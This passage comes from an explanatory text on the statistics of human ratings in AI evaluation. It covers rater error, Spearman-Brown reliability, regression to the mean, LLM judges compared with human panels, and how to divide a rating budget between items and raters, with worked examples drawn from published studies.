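Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, and $a_i$ is how far the item's large-sample value lies above or below it. The term $b_r$ is the rater's usual deviation from other raters, which is negative for a severe rater. The residual $e_{ir}$ covers everything else, such as the rater's particular liking for this item, a lapse of attention, or the noise that makes Ruth score the same answer differently on two occasions. This model is cruder than the threshold model because it treats the categories as evenly spaced and has no term for centrality.

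The average of K raters is

$$\bar{y}_i = \mu + a_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_r b_r + \frac{1}{K}\sum_r e_{ir}$$

With a very large number of raters the two sums average out to zero, leaving the large-sample value, $\mu + a_i$. With a few raters they leave an error. The variances of independent errors add up, and dividing a sum by K divides its variance by K², so the variance of the error is the single-rater variance divided by K. Its square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the average and the large-sample value:

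$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}{K}}$$

Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, rater severity has a variance of 0.1 and the residual a variance of 0.5. If each item gets its own raters, the standard error of an item's average score is √0.6, or 0.77, with one rater, 0.45 with three and 0.24 with ten. Halving the error takes four times as many raters. If the errors follow a normal curve, a three-rater average differs from the large-sample value by more than half a point for 26% of items, and a ten-rater average does so for 4%.

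These variances are round numbers for illustration, but the severity variance is not exaggerated. Xu and colleagues' four annotators had average scores that differed by up to 0.88 points on a 1–5 scale, which suggests a severity variance of nearly 0.2.

The formula assumes K different people. Asking one person three times reduces the error much less than asking three people, because the person's severity and lasting opinion of the item stay the same. If lasting opinions about particular items contribute 0.3 to the residual variance and momentary noise contributes 0.2, repetition reduces only the noise. The standard error after three ratings by one person is then 0.68, only slightly lower than the 0.77 for a single rating.

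Language models used as judges are an extreme case because they often have almost no momentary noise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, but its average scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average scores of nine people.

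### Estimating the error from the scores

A developer doesn't know the variances in advance and has to estimate them from the ratings, but three ratings of a single item are too few for this. The chatbot's answer about the government scheme received a 5, a 4 and a 3, which have a standard deviation of 1 and give a standard error of 0.58. That estimate is so uncertain that the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5, past the top of the scale. If all three raters had chosen 5, the estimated standard error would have been zero.

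Pooling the items works better. When each item has its own raters, the developer can estimate the variances in three steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the K scores within each item and average it over all the items. This estimates the variance of severity and residual together, 0.6 in the example.
2. Calculate the variance of the item averages. This contains the real differences between items plus the leftover error, or 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6 with three raters.
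3. Subtract the leftover error, 0.6/3 = 0.2, from the second figure. The remaining 0.4 is the variance of the large-sample values.

The resulting standard error describes a typical item. It is too small for items that divide people and too large for items everyone agrees on.

### The reliability of an average

An error of 0.45 matters more when the items are nearly equal in quality than when they range from terrible to excellent. Reliability takes this into account by comparing the error with the differences between items. In the example, items account for 0.4 of a total variance of 1.0, so single-rater reliability (R1) is 0.4. For the average of K raters the error variance is K times smaller:

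$$R_K = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2)/K}$$

Multiply the top and bottom by K and divide both by the total variance of a single score. The top becomes K·R1. The bottom becomes K·R1 + (1 − R1), because severity and residual make up the share of the variance that the items do not. The result is the *Spearman-Brown formula*:

$$R_K = \frac{K R_1}{1 + (K-1) R_1}$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is lengthened. Extra raters have the same effect as extra test questions. With the example's variances:

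| Raters (K) | Standard error | Reliability of the average | Standard deviation of the averages | Two random items in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 88% |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 93% |

The last column gives the chance that the item with the higher average also has the higher large-sample value, assuming normal distributions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three raters do better than one, but they still put one pair in five in the wrong order.

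The formula holds only if the raters are about equally good and their errors are independent. Adding careless people to a careful panel helps less than the formula predicts, and raters' errors are not independent if they discuss the items before scoring.

The right R1 also depends on whether the same raters score every item. If the same three people do, their severity shifts all the averages equally and can't affect the ranking. A developer who cares only about the ranking can then leave severity out of the error, which raises R1 from 0.40 to 0.44 and the three-rater reliability from 0.67 to 0.71. If each item gets new raters, a good answer can rank low because its raters happened to be severe, so severity has to count as error.

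### Reliability in practice

Creativity ratings have almost exactly the reliability assumed in the example. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) tested how well AI systems can turn an unfinished shape into an original drawing. To plan their ratings, they analysed AuDrA, a public collection of drawings that people had made from similar shapes. Fifty raters had scored the creativity of 11,075 of these drawings from 1 to 5, with a median of eight ratings per drawing. R1 was 0.39, counting rater severity as error, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.84 for a drawing with eight ratings and 0.66 for one with three.

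Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender first ran a trial with 30 drawings by the AI systems, which gave an R1 of 0.33. At that R1, twelve raters would reach a reliability of 0.85. The full study, with twelve raters per drawing, reached 0.80, which corresponds to an R1 of 0.25. The 0.80 comes from a version of the intraclass correlation that leaves out severity, so it is not strictly comparable with the 0.85. Thirty drawings are too few to measure R1 precisely. The researchers had expected this and set the number of raters, K, using the lower end of the trial's confidence interval, an R1 of 0.21, at which twelve raters would still reach 0.76.

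The human scores in Tiwari's study are at the other extreme. The nine annotators scored the same 300 answers, and the correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967, ranging from 0.939 to 0.990. With 0.967 as R1, the formula gives a reliability of 0.996 for all nine, and Tiwari reports the same value from a direct calculation that counts differences in severity as error. One annotator would have been enough for most purposes, since the other eight raised reliability by only about 0.03.

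Few developers should expect agreement this high. The graduate students in Li and colleagues' experiment used the same 0–100 scale and had a single-rater reliability of about 0.63. The answers in Tiwari's study came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half the answers were no longer than 77 characters. Such a model probably produces both correct answers and obvious failures, which are easy to tell apart. The description of the annotation also omits who the nine raters were and how they were trained, so it is unclear whether another nine would agree as well.

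Reliability depends on both the raters and the items. Suppose the raters in the example score only answers from two excellent systems, and the variance between items falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The raters are no worse, and the standard error with three of them is still 0.45, but R1 falls to 0.14 and the reliability of a three-rater average falls to 0.33. A reliability estimate from an old benchmark with both good and bad outputs can therefore be far too high for a new set in which nearly everything is good, though the standard error carries over somewhat better.

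### Unreliable averages as a reference

Noise in human averages also makes any automated scorer look worse than it is. Even a scorer that gave every item its exact large-sample value could not predict the errors in averages from a few raters. Its correlation with those averages would be at most the square root of the averages' reliability, which is 0.82 for three raters in the example.

Noise in the human averages affects a common way to check whether a model can replace human raters, which is to correlate its ratings with a sample of human ones. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a guide to collecting word ratings from language models, recommends this check and gives a correlation below 0.7 as an example of a result poor enough to make the model's ratings "of little use in replacing human data". If the human sample had a reliability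 of 0.67, a model whose ratings correlate at 0.85 with the large-sample values would fall below that level, because the observed correlation would be about 0.69. The guide also recommends comparing the model's correlation with the correlation between separate sets of human ratings, and that comparison allows for the noise.

In Tiwari's study, the human averages have a reliability of 0.996, which permits a correlation of up to 0.998. The judge's correlation of 0.275 therefore reflects real disagreement with the annotators rather than noise in their averages.

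### Averages that spread too widely

Each average is the item's large-sample value plus an error, so averages vary more across items than large-sample values do. In the example, the large-sample values have a variance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.63. Error adds 0.2 to the variance of three-rater averages, giving them a variance of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

The extra spread inflates counts of very good and very bad items. If the overall mean is 3 and the scores follow a normal curve, 5.7% of items have a large-sample value above 4, but 9.8% have a three-rater average above 4. A developer who counts items with a three-rater average above 4 as "good" would overstate their share by more than two thirds, and would overstate the share of items below 2 by the same proportion.

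This effect is the opposite of scale compression, but the two can occur together. Compression first reduces the differences between large-sample values, and rater error then spreads the averages around those values. In the earlier example of raters who differ in severity, two answers that should have been 2 points apart had large-sample values only 1.45 points apart. If all differences shrank in that proportion, answers whose qualities had a standard deviation of 0.87 would have large-sample values with a standard deviation of 0.63 and three-rater averages with a standard deviation of 0.77. The spread of the averages is close to that of the qualities, but a third of the variance in the averages is error. Stretching the scores to undo the compression would also stretch the errors.

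Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, show how the distribution of averages changes as more ratings are collected. They wanted to choose between two filters that keep controversial questions from reaching a company's chatbot. They took 50 questions on which the filters disagreed and asked 80 people to rate ten each, so each question received about 16 ratings. Raters judged whether a question called for a subjective or value-based answer, with "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 3. Agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21).

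The researchers plotted the 50 averages using all 800 ratings and using samples of 100, 300 and 600. The distribution approached its final shape as the sample grew. A sample of 100 contains about two ratings per question. If alpha is a rough estimate of R1, the reliability of the averages would be about 0.35 with 100 ratings, 0.61 with 300, 0.76 with 600 and 0.81 with all 800.

The plot can't establish Kraus and Kroll's conclusion that the full sample shows what a survey of all their users would find. The 600 ratings were three quarters of the 800, so the two curves had to look alike, whether or not 800 ratings were enough. By the formula, error still accounts for nearly a fifth of the variance in the final averages. Their practical conclusion is that people considered most of the questions subjective, so the stricter filter was the better choice. This conclusion is safer than any single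 question's average because it draws on all 800 ratings.

### Averages from whole numbers

The additive model allows an average to take any value, but three whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can produce only 13 averages: 1, 1.33, 1.67 and so on up to 5. Five ratings can produce 21, and ten can produce 41. If three people rate each of 200 answers, many answers must therefore tie, including some whose large-sample values differ.

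Some items can't get the right average at all. Suppose that 60% of people would give an answer a 5, 30% would give it a 4 and 10% a 3. Its large-sample value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5, which three raters can't produce. These are the averages they would produce instead:

| Average of three raters | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 21.6% |
| 4.67 | 32.4% |
| 4.33 | 27.0% |
| 4.00 | 13.5% |
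| 3.67 or lower | 5.5% |

In 22% of draws (0.6³), all three raters give the answer a 5. Its average is then 5 and the scores show no disagreement, although 40% of the population would have scored it lower. With ten raters, a unanimous 5 would occur in only 0.6% of draws.

If a system produced 200 answers exactly like this one, about 43 would receive a perfect average and about 11 would receive 3.67 or lower. Someone reading the results might find a plausible pattern among the 43, even though all 200 answers are equally good.

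### Why the top-scoring items fall back

If three new people rated those 43 perfect-scoring answers, the new averages would centre on 4.5, half a point lower. The answers reached the top of the list because their first raters happened to be generous, and new raters have no reason to favour the same answers.

Items usually differ in quality, so the top-scoring items fall only part of the way back to the mean when new raters score them. In the additive model with three raters for each of 200 items and an overall mean of 3, the 20 items with the highest averages would score about 4.36, which is 1.36 above the mean. The reliability of 0.67 means that, on average, two thirds of this advantage is real and one third is favourable error, so new raters would give the same 20 items about 3.91. Statisticians call this fall *regression to the mean*, and moving every average towards the mean to allow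 for it is called *shrinkage*.

The lowest-scoring items rise for the same reason. The bottom 20 would average about 1.64 at first and about 2.09 when rated again. A developer who rewrote the 20 worst answers and sent them to new raters would therefore see an improvement of about 0.45 points even if the rewriting had no effect. To measure the effect of rewriting, the developer could rewrite only half of those answers, chosen at random, and have the new raters score all 20. Scores in both halves would rise through regression to the mean, and any difference between the halves would be due to the rewriting or to chance.

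If the same raters scored the items again, their severity and lasting opinions would recur, so the top items would fall less than they would with new raters. The smaller drop would understate the error in the first scores, because the recurring part would remain.

### What more items cannot fix

Developers often care about a system's average over many items. Averaging over items cancels most of the residual error, so a benchmark with hundreds of items can work with few raters per item, but rater severity cancels only if the raters change from item to item.

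Suppose that one panel of three people scores all of system A's answers and another panel of three scores all of system B's. Each panel's average severity has a variance of 0.1/3. The difference between the panels has twice that variance, and so a standard deviation of √0.067, or 0.26. Every item in a system's set carries the same shift, so more items do not reduce it. The table gives the standard error of the difference between the two systems' averages. It treats their answers as separate random samples:

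| Items per system | A different panel for each system | The same panel for both, or new raters for each item |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

If separate panels rate 2,000 items per system, the developer pays for 12,000 ratings and gets a less precise estimate of the difference between the systems than 120 ratings from a shared panel would have given.

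The usual significance test doesn't detect this problem because it estimates the error from how much a system's item averages vary, and a shift shared by all the items doesn't change that variation. With 200 items per system, the developer would calculate a standard error of about 0.08 when the true one is 0.27. Two equally good systems would then appear significantly different in about 58% of such comparisons, instead of the 5% expected from a valid test at the 5% level.

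Increasing each panel to ten people reduces the standard deviation due to severity from 0.26 to 0.14. Having one panel score both systems is cheaper and removes the effect of severity on the comparison entirely.

Even with a shared panel, adding items can't reduce the error that arises when a rater likes one system's style, such as its brisk tone or long lists, and rewards it in every answer. The additive model has no term for this because it assumes that residuals are unrelated from one item to the next. Such preferences may be another reason, besides centrality, why the AI audiologist's lead over the human audiologists varied so much among the four raters. Scoring another thousand cases would measure those four leads more precisely but would do little to predict the lead that a fifth rater would find.

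### How many people a model's rating is worth

The quality of a model's ratings can also be expressed as a number of people. If the model's ratings track the large-sample values as well as the averages of three people do, one rating from the model is worth three people's ratings. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, calls this figure the "number needed to beat" and measures it for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

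Trott used four published collections of word ratings. In each, a typical word or sentence pair had ratings from at least ten people. He recruited new participants to rate the same material, drew groups of every possible size from them, and calculated how well each group's averages correlated with the published ones. The "number needed to beat" is the smallest group size at which people's averages correlated significantly better with the published ones than GPT-4's ratings did. To avoid making the comparison too easy for GPT-4, he excluded participants whose ratings correlated below 0.1 with the published ratings and, in three of the four experiments, those who failed an attention check.

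The first two columns of figures below are average correlations with the published ratings. The last column is the group size that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the single-person correlations, allowing for noise in the published averages.

| Ratings | One person | GPT-4 | People needed, measured | People needed, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How related two uses of a word are | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
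| How concrete a word is | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| How much a word's form resembles its meaning | 0.37 | 0.60 | 5 to 8 | 5 |
| How positive a word is | 0.55 | 0.75 | 11 | 4 |

The formula does well on the first two tasks and tolerably on the third, where the measured number depends on the statistical test. It fails badly on ratings of how positive a word is. It predicts that four people would be enough to beat GPT-4, but it took 11, and by another measure of correlation no group size did. Trott notes that the words were divided into lists that differed in difficulty and in number of participants, so the results for different group sizes come partly from different words. The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable, but participants varied widely on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in their individual correlations. The need for 11 people is therefore weak evidence that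 GPT-4 was exceptionally good at this task.

Newer models are not necessarily equivalent to more human raters than older ones. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared GPT-5 with 36 human raters and found that its ratings matched the average of the other raters better than 29 of the 36 people did. Its ratings were still only about as good as the average of two people's. A model can do better than most individuals and worse than a very small panel because averaging even two people's ratings removes a good deal of error. With the R1 of 0.4 used above, one person's scores correlate at 0.63 with the large-sample values, and a two-person average correlates at 0.76.

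The number of human raters a model is equivalent to reflects only how well the model ranks items. Correlations ignore a constant shift, and one of Tiwari's judges scored answers an average of 23 points higher than people did on a 100-point scale. Such a judge could rank answers as well as several people combined and still be useless for deciding whether an answer deserves at least 70. The number also applies to only one task, since it ranged from 2 to 11 for the same model.

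If a model's rating is about as informative as a few people's, adding it should help a small panel but make little difference to a large one. Trott combined the ratings either by counting GPT-4 as one more participant or by giving its rating the same weight as the whole human average. Both methods beat human ratings alone for groups of fewer than six when rating concreteness and fewer than four when rating relatedness. Equal weighting became less effective with larger groups, presumably because a rating as informative as two or three people's then had as much influence as all the participants' ratings together.

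*ACORN* (2024), a study of how well language models evaluate explanations, found a similar but less favourable result using majority votes. Adding a model to one or two human raters slightly raised the vote's correlation with a five-person reference, by 0.016 and 0.019. With three or more human raters, adding the model gave no improvement and sometimes made the vote worse. Adding another human always helped more than adding the model. However, this comparison favours people because the human raters were drawn from the same five who made up the reference, so their errors, unlike the model's, were partly included in it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* avoids this by leaving the sampled people out of the average it compares them with.

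## How to divide a rating budget between items and raters

A developer who can pay for 600 ratings could have one person score each of 600 answers, three people score each of 200, or ten people score each of 60. The best split depends on whether the developer wants to know how good the system is on average or how good each answer is.

Take the variances from the earlier example, 0.4 between items and 0.6 for severity and residual together. If each item gets its own raters, the variance of the system's average score is

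$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}{N K}$$

The second term depends only on the total number of ratings, so the split between items and raters doesn't change it. The first term reflects chance in which prompts the developer chose, and only more items reduce it. For the reliability of a single item's score, only K, the number of raters per item, matters.

| Raters per item (K) | Items (N) | Standard error of the system's average | Standard error of one item's average |
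|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.041 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.088 | 0.24 |

One rater per item gives the least precise item scores but the most precise system average, provided an extra item costs nothing beyond its ratings. If preparing an item costs *c* times as much as one rating, the system average is most precise with about $\sqrt{c\,(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2)/\sigma_a^2}$ raters per item. With these variances and *c* = 6, that is three raters.

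### The Google and RIT simulator

Korn and Welty, who recommend more than ten raters in many cases, had a different kind of evaluation in mind. In theirs, people label items, for instance by marking comments as toxic or not, and the developer tests how well two models reproduce the labels. The evidence comes from Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a collaboration between Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). No dataset has enough labels to try out every split, so they wrote a simulator, which works in five steps:

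1. Fit a distribution to a real dataset that describes how people's responses divide among the categories. The simulator can then invent new items. For one invented comment, 70% of people might choose "toxic".
2. Draw K human labels for each of N items.
3. Create two models of known quality. Model A draws its answers from the same proportions as people do, so it answers "toxic" 70% of the time. Model B mixes those proportions with random ones. If the random share of "toxic" is 10% and the mix is 30% random, B answers "toxic" 52% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10%).
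4. Score both models against the human labels, repeat this 1,000 times, and compare the results with runs in which the two models are equally good. This gives a p-value, the chance of seeing such a gap between equal models.
5. Repeat everything for budgets (N × K) from 100 to 50,000 and for K from 1 to 500.

Since A is better by construction, a good split gives a low p-value. Pandita and colleagues scored the models in several ways. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which a model's most frequent answer matches the most frequent human label. *Total variation* is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's proportions and the human ones. If people split 60/40 on a comment and a model splits 90/10, the comment is a full match under accuracy but has an error of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 under total variation.

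For a 30% random mix, the table shows the smallest budget at which the difference between A and B was significant, and the K with the lowest p-value at that budget. The last column divides the budget by K.

| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best K | Total variation: items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
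| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, type of event | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

When the metric is accuracy, more items work better than more raters per item in four of the five datasets. More responses per item can even hide the difference between the models. With many responses, model B's 52% for "toxic" becomes a majority that matches the human majority, so B looks as good as A. When the metric is total variation, more raters per item work better, because the metric is calculated from the proportions themselves and a few labels give a poor estimate of a proportion.

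Korn and Welty conclude from these results that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, that the metric should determine the split between items and raters, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. That number is enough for every dataset on at least one metric, but it is specific to this gap between the models, and a smaller gap would require more ratings.

### How far to trust the simulated splits

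Few developers would accept a benchmark of only one or eight comments. The simulator can use so few because it damages model B to the same degree on every item, so any item can reveal the problem. Real models often differ on only some kinds of prompt. If a model fails on 5% of prompts, a random set of eight will include none of them about two times in three, however many people label it.

In the simulator, K is both the number of ratings per item and the number of answers each model produces per item, so the results don't separate the benefit of more ratings from the benefit of more answers. A developer could sample more answers cheaply without hiring more raters.

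Counting how often the better model came out ahead also gives less support for large K than the p-values do. In one set of runs on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings, A, the better model, had the better total variation in 86% of simulated tests with one rater per item, 78% with five, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. The confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with between one and eight raters per item.

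*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading labels out helped, even when the aim was to predict a whole panel's responses. It used three collections of conversations that several people had labelled for emotion. In one of them, the first extra label on an item reduced the prediction error (log loss) by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. In all 15 simulated comparisons with a fixed budget, spreading the labels evenly over items beat concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper limits this conclusion to its own datasets and procedure.

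The figures in *Forest vs Tree* do not apply directly to average scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulator treats responses as unordered categories, so confusing a 4 with a 5 is as bad as confusing a 1 with a 5, and it never calculates an average. Pandita and colleagues also have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say their lab could not afford. Their finding that the choice of metric can reverse the best split between items and raters still applies.

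### Resampling items and responses

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the averages that developers use. Some of its seven datasets have ordered scores, including product reviews from 1 to 5 stars and toxicity ratings on a 5-point scale. Its main metric is *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a model's score for an item and that item's average human score.

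Homan and colleagues test for a difference with a version of the *bootstrap*, a method that creates imitation test sets by drawing at random from the real one. The usual bootstrap draws items and keeps each item's average score fixed. Their version also draws at random from each item's individual responses. An item with scores of 5, 4 and 3 might contribute 5, 5 and 3 to one imitation set and 4, 3 and 3 to the next, giving averages of 4.33 and 3.33. In their simulations, this two-stage method needed less data than standard tests to detect a real difference 90% of the time.

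Because most of the datasets have only three to six ratings per item, Homan and colleagues also fitted distributions to them and simulated larger versions. They report that with 1,000 items, a test based on mean absolute error needs at least 25 raters per item. For a moderate difference between the models, the smallest sufficient budget ranged from 2,000 ratings for the toxicity data to 100,000 for a set of tweets about Brexit. In six of the seven datasets, using 100 raters per item gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

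They conclude that the existing datasets have too few responses per item. This is clearly true of three of them, which contain fewer ratings than the simulation required even with the best split. The Brexit set, for example, has 1,120 tweets with six ratings each, or 6,720 in total. The case is weaker for the other four, which have enough ratings (more than half a million in the toxicity data) but spread them over more items.

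When models are compared by mean absolute error, more raters per item are better than more items, because noise in the human averages shrinks the measured difference between the models. Suppose model A predicts every item's large-sample value exactly and model B is always 0.3 too high. With the variances used above and one rater per item, A's mean absolute error is 0.62 and B's is 0.66. With ten raters, the errors are 0.20 and 0.33. The gap grows from about 0.05 to 0.13, which more than makes up for having a tenth as many items. With 600 ratings in total, the gap is 4.0 times its standard error with one rater per item, 4.6 times with ten and 5.3 times with thirty.

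Squaring the errors instead of taking absolute values removes this advantage. In the same example, the gap is then 4.7 times its standard error for every K. A developer who can't afford 25 raters per item may therefore do better by changing the metric. A weakness of both the example and the simulations is that B is wrong by the same amount on every item. If B's errors vary across items, having more items becomes more valuable.

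Homan and colleagues do not model which rater gave each response, so their simulations have no consistently severe or lenient raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared three ways of resampling ratings. With a rating budget of 1,000, changing the resampling method reduced the number of responses per item (K) needed for significance from 100 to 40. The K that any of these simulators recommends therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about raters.

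### System rankings in machine translation

An earlier Google study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), recommended the opposite, one rating per item. It examined how to rank translation systems. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned the number and severity of the errors into a score. The study covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating from English into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated each system's translation of each document.

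Riley and colleagues had three ratings for everything, so they could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the real ratings. They judged each design by its *stable ranking probability*, the share of study pairs that agree when both studies use that design. A pair agrees if every two systems that differ significantly in the first study are in the same order in the second, even if the second study's differences are not significant. A single reversal counts as failure, which makes the measure strict but sensitive to differences between similar systems.

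The largest improvement came from giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations at random. The rater's severity and any dislike of a particular kind of text then affect all the systems alike. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) likewise recommends testing models on the same items, because a difference in item difficulty can otherwise look like a difference between models.

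The results on how to divide work among raters conflicted. Rankings were more stable for German when raters did equal shares, and for Chinese when a few raters did most of the work. Riley and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern in the Chinese data. The Chinese raters disagreed more than the German raters about individual documents (average rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.40) but agreed more about the overall ranking of systems (0.85 against 0.69). Any one Chinese rater would therefore reach much the same ranking after enough documents, but dividing the documents among many raters left each with too few. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement over single documents. This recommendation is tentative because each result comes from only one dataset.

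For a fixed budget, rating each of *n* documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating each of *n*/2 documents twice. The formula at the start of the section predicts this, since the ranking depends on system averages. *Forest vs Tree* tests models against human labels, whereas the translators scored the systems' outputs directly, so the two results do not conflict. Most developers who collect scores from 1 to 5 also have raters score outputs directly.

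The translators were experienced professionals, and no item had more than three ratings. Items rated by crowd workers might need more. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work that needed at least 15 crowd-worker ratings to score a single translated segment. That work aimed at accurate scores for individual items, which would favour more raters per item over more items, whoever the raters were.

### Choosing K from a pilot

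A developer who needs reliable scores for individual items can use a small pilot to decide how many raters to hire. Setting the reliability of the average in the Spearman-Brown formula to a target R and solving for K gives

$$K = \frac{R}{1-R} \cdot \frac{1-R_1}{R_1}$$

rounded up to a whole number. For a target of 0.75, the first fraction is 3, so K is 3(1 − R1)/R1.

| Single-rater reliability (R1) | Raters for 0.75 | Raters for 0.90 |
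|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 27 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 |

The required number of raters changes fastest when R1 is low, so a small error in the pilot's estimate can change it a lot. PainterBench's pilot estimated an R1 of 0.33 for creativity, which means seven raters under the rule. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender instead used the lower confidence limit of 0.21, calculated by a bootstrap over the drawings, which means 12. Their raters also judged whether each drawing was recognizable, and the lower limit for that question was 0.29, which means eight. They used 12 raters for both questions and had set a maximum of 25 in advance, in case the pilot went badly.

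Choosing 12 raters instead of seven added 15,000 ratings per question for the study's 3,000 drawings. The extra ratings were probably worthwhile, because seven raters would have reached a reliability of only 0.70 at the full study's R1 of about 0.25, although nine would have been enough.

The target is a convention from guidelines in which 0.75 counts as "good". PainterBench needed reliable scores for single drawings because its developers also trained an automated scorer on them. If they had wanted only each AI system's average creativity, more drawings with fewer raters each would have given a more precise estimate for the same money. A pilot should use outputs like those in the full study, since R1 falls when the items are more alike.

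### Planning items and raters together

The pilot rule sets K but not N. *Generalizability theory*, an extension of classical test theory, helps choose both. In the first stage, a group of raters scores the same outputs from several systems, and the developer estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. The second stage, called a *decision study* or *D-study*, uses these estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

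Suppose every rater on a panel of K people scores every system's answer to every one of N prompts. Adapting the list of variance components in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter to a comparison of systems, the reliability of the systems' averages is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{N} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{K} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sir}^2}{NK}}$$

$\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of real differences between systems. The term $\sigma_{si}^2$ arises because some systems do better on some prompts, $\sigma_{sr}^2$ arises because some raters like some systems' style, and $\sigma_{sir}^2$ covers everything else. Raters' overall severity and prompts' overall difficulty drop out because they affect all the systems equally. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the general principle of dividing each variance by the number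 of things the design averages over.

Take illustrative values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.50 for the four variances, and a budget of 600 ratings per system:

| Raters on the panel | Prompts | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.0213 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.0090 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.0072 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.0078 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.0165 | 0.86 |

The best panel has about six people. A single rater is a poor choice here because the same panel scores every item, so one person's taste for a system's style would affect the scores on all 600 prompts. One rating per item was the best choice in the first table of this section, but that table assumed new raters for every item.

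A developer can have many raters overall and still collect only one rating per answer. If 30 people divide the 600 prompts, with each person scoring all the systems' answers to 20 prompts, the rater term becomes 0.02/30, the error variance falls to 0.0020, and reliability rises to 0.98. This design uses the same number of ratings as the panel of six and has less than a third of its error variance. It also follows Riley and colleagues' advice to give all the systems' outputs for one input to the same rater. However, a single person's score is weak evidence about any particular answer. And because the raters score no items in common, a later analysis has little basis for separating severe raters from poor items.

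Educational researchers routinely use such planning studies. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) projected the reliability of test-takers' writing scores for one to four writing tasks and one to four raters. With two tasks and two raters, the projected reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Each added task or rater raised the projected reliability, and the second rater raised it more than the third or fourth. In AI evaluation, the test-takers correspond to AI systems and the writing tasks to prompts, but the figures apply only to that test.

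A planning study's projections depend on the estimates from its first stage. A pilot with only three raters and three systems would leave the estimate of $\sigma_{sr}^2$ very uncertain, so it is sensible to repeat the projection with a value two or three times as high and see whether the preferred design changes.

### Relying on one expert

For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" instead of several raters. This could be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert may listen to colleagues but makes the final decision, which avoids long arguments over standards. A company that seems to need five experts to judge one interaction may have given its product too broad a purpose. The page makes an exception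 for larger organisations and those working across cultures, which may need several annotators and should then measure their agreement.

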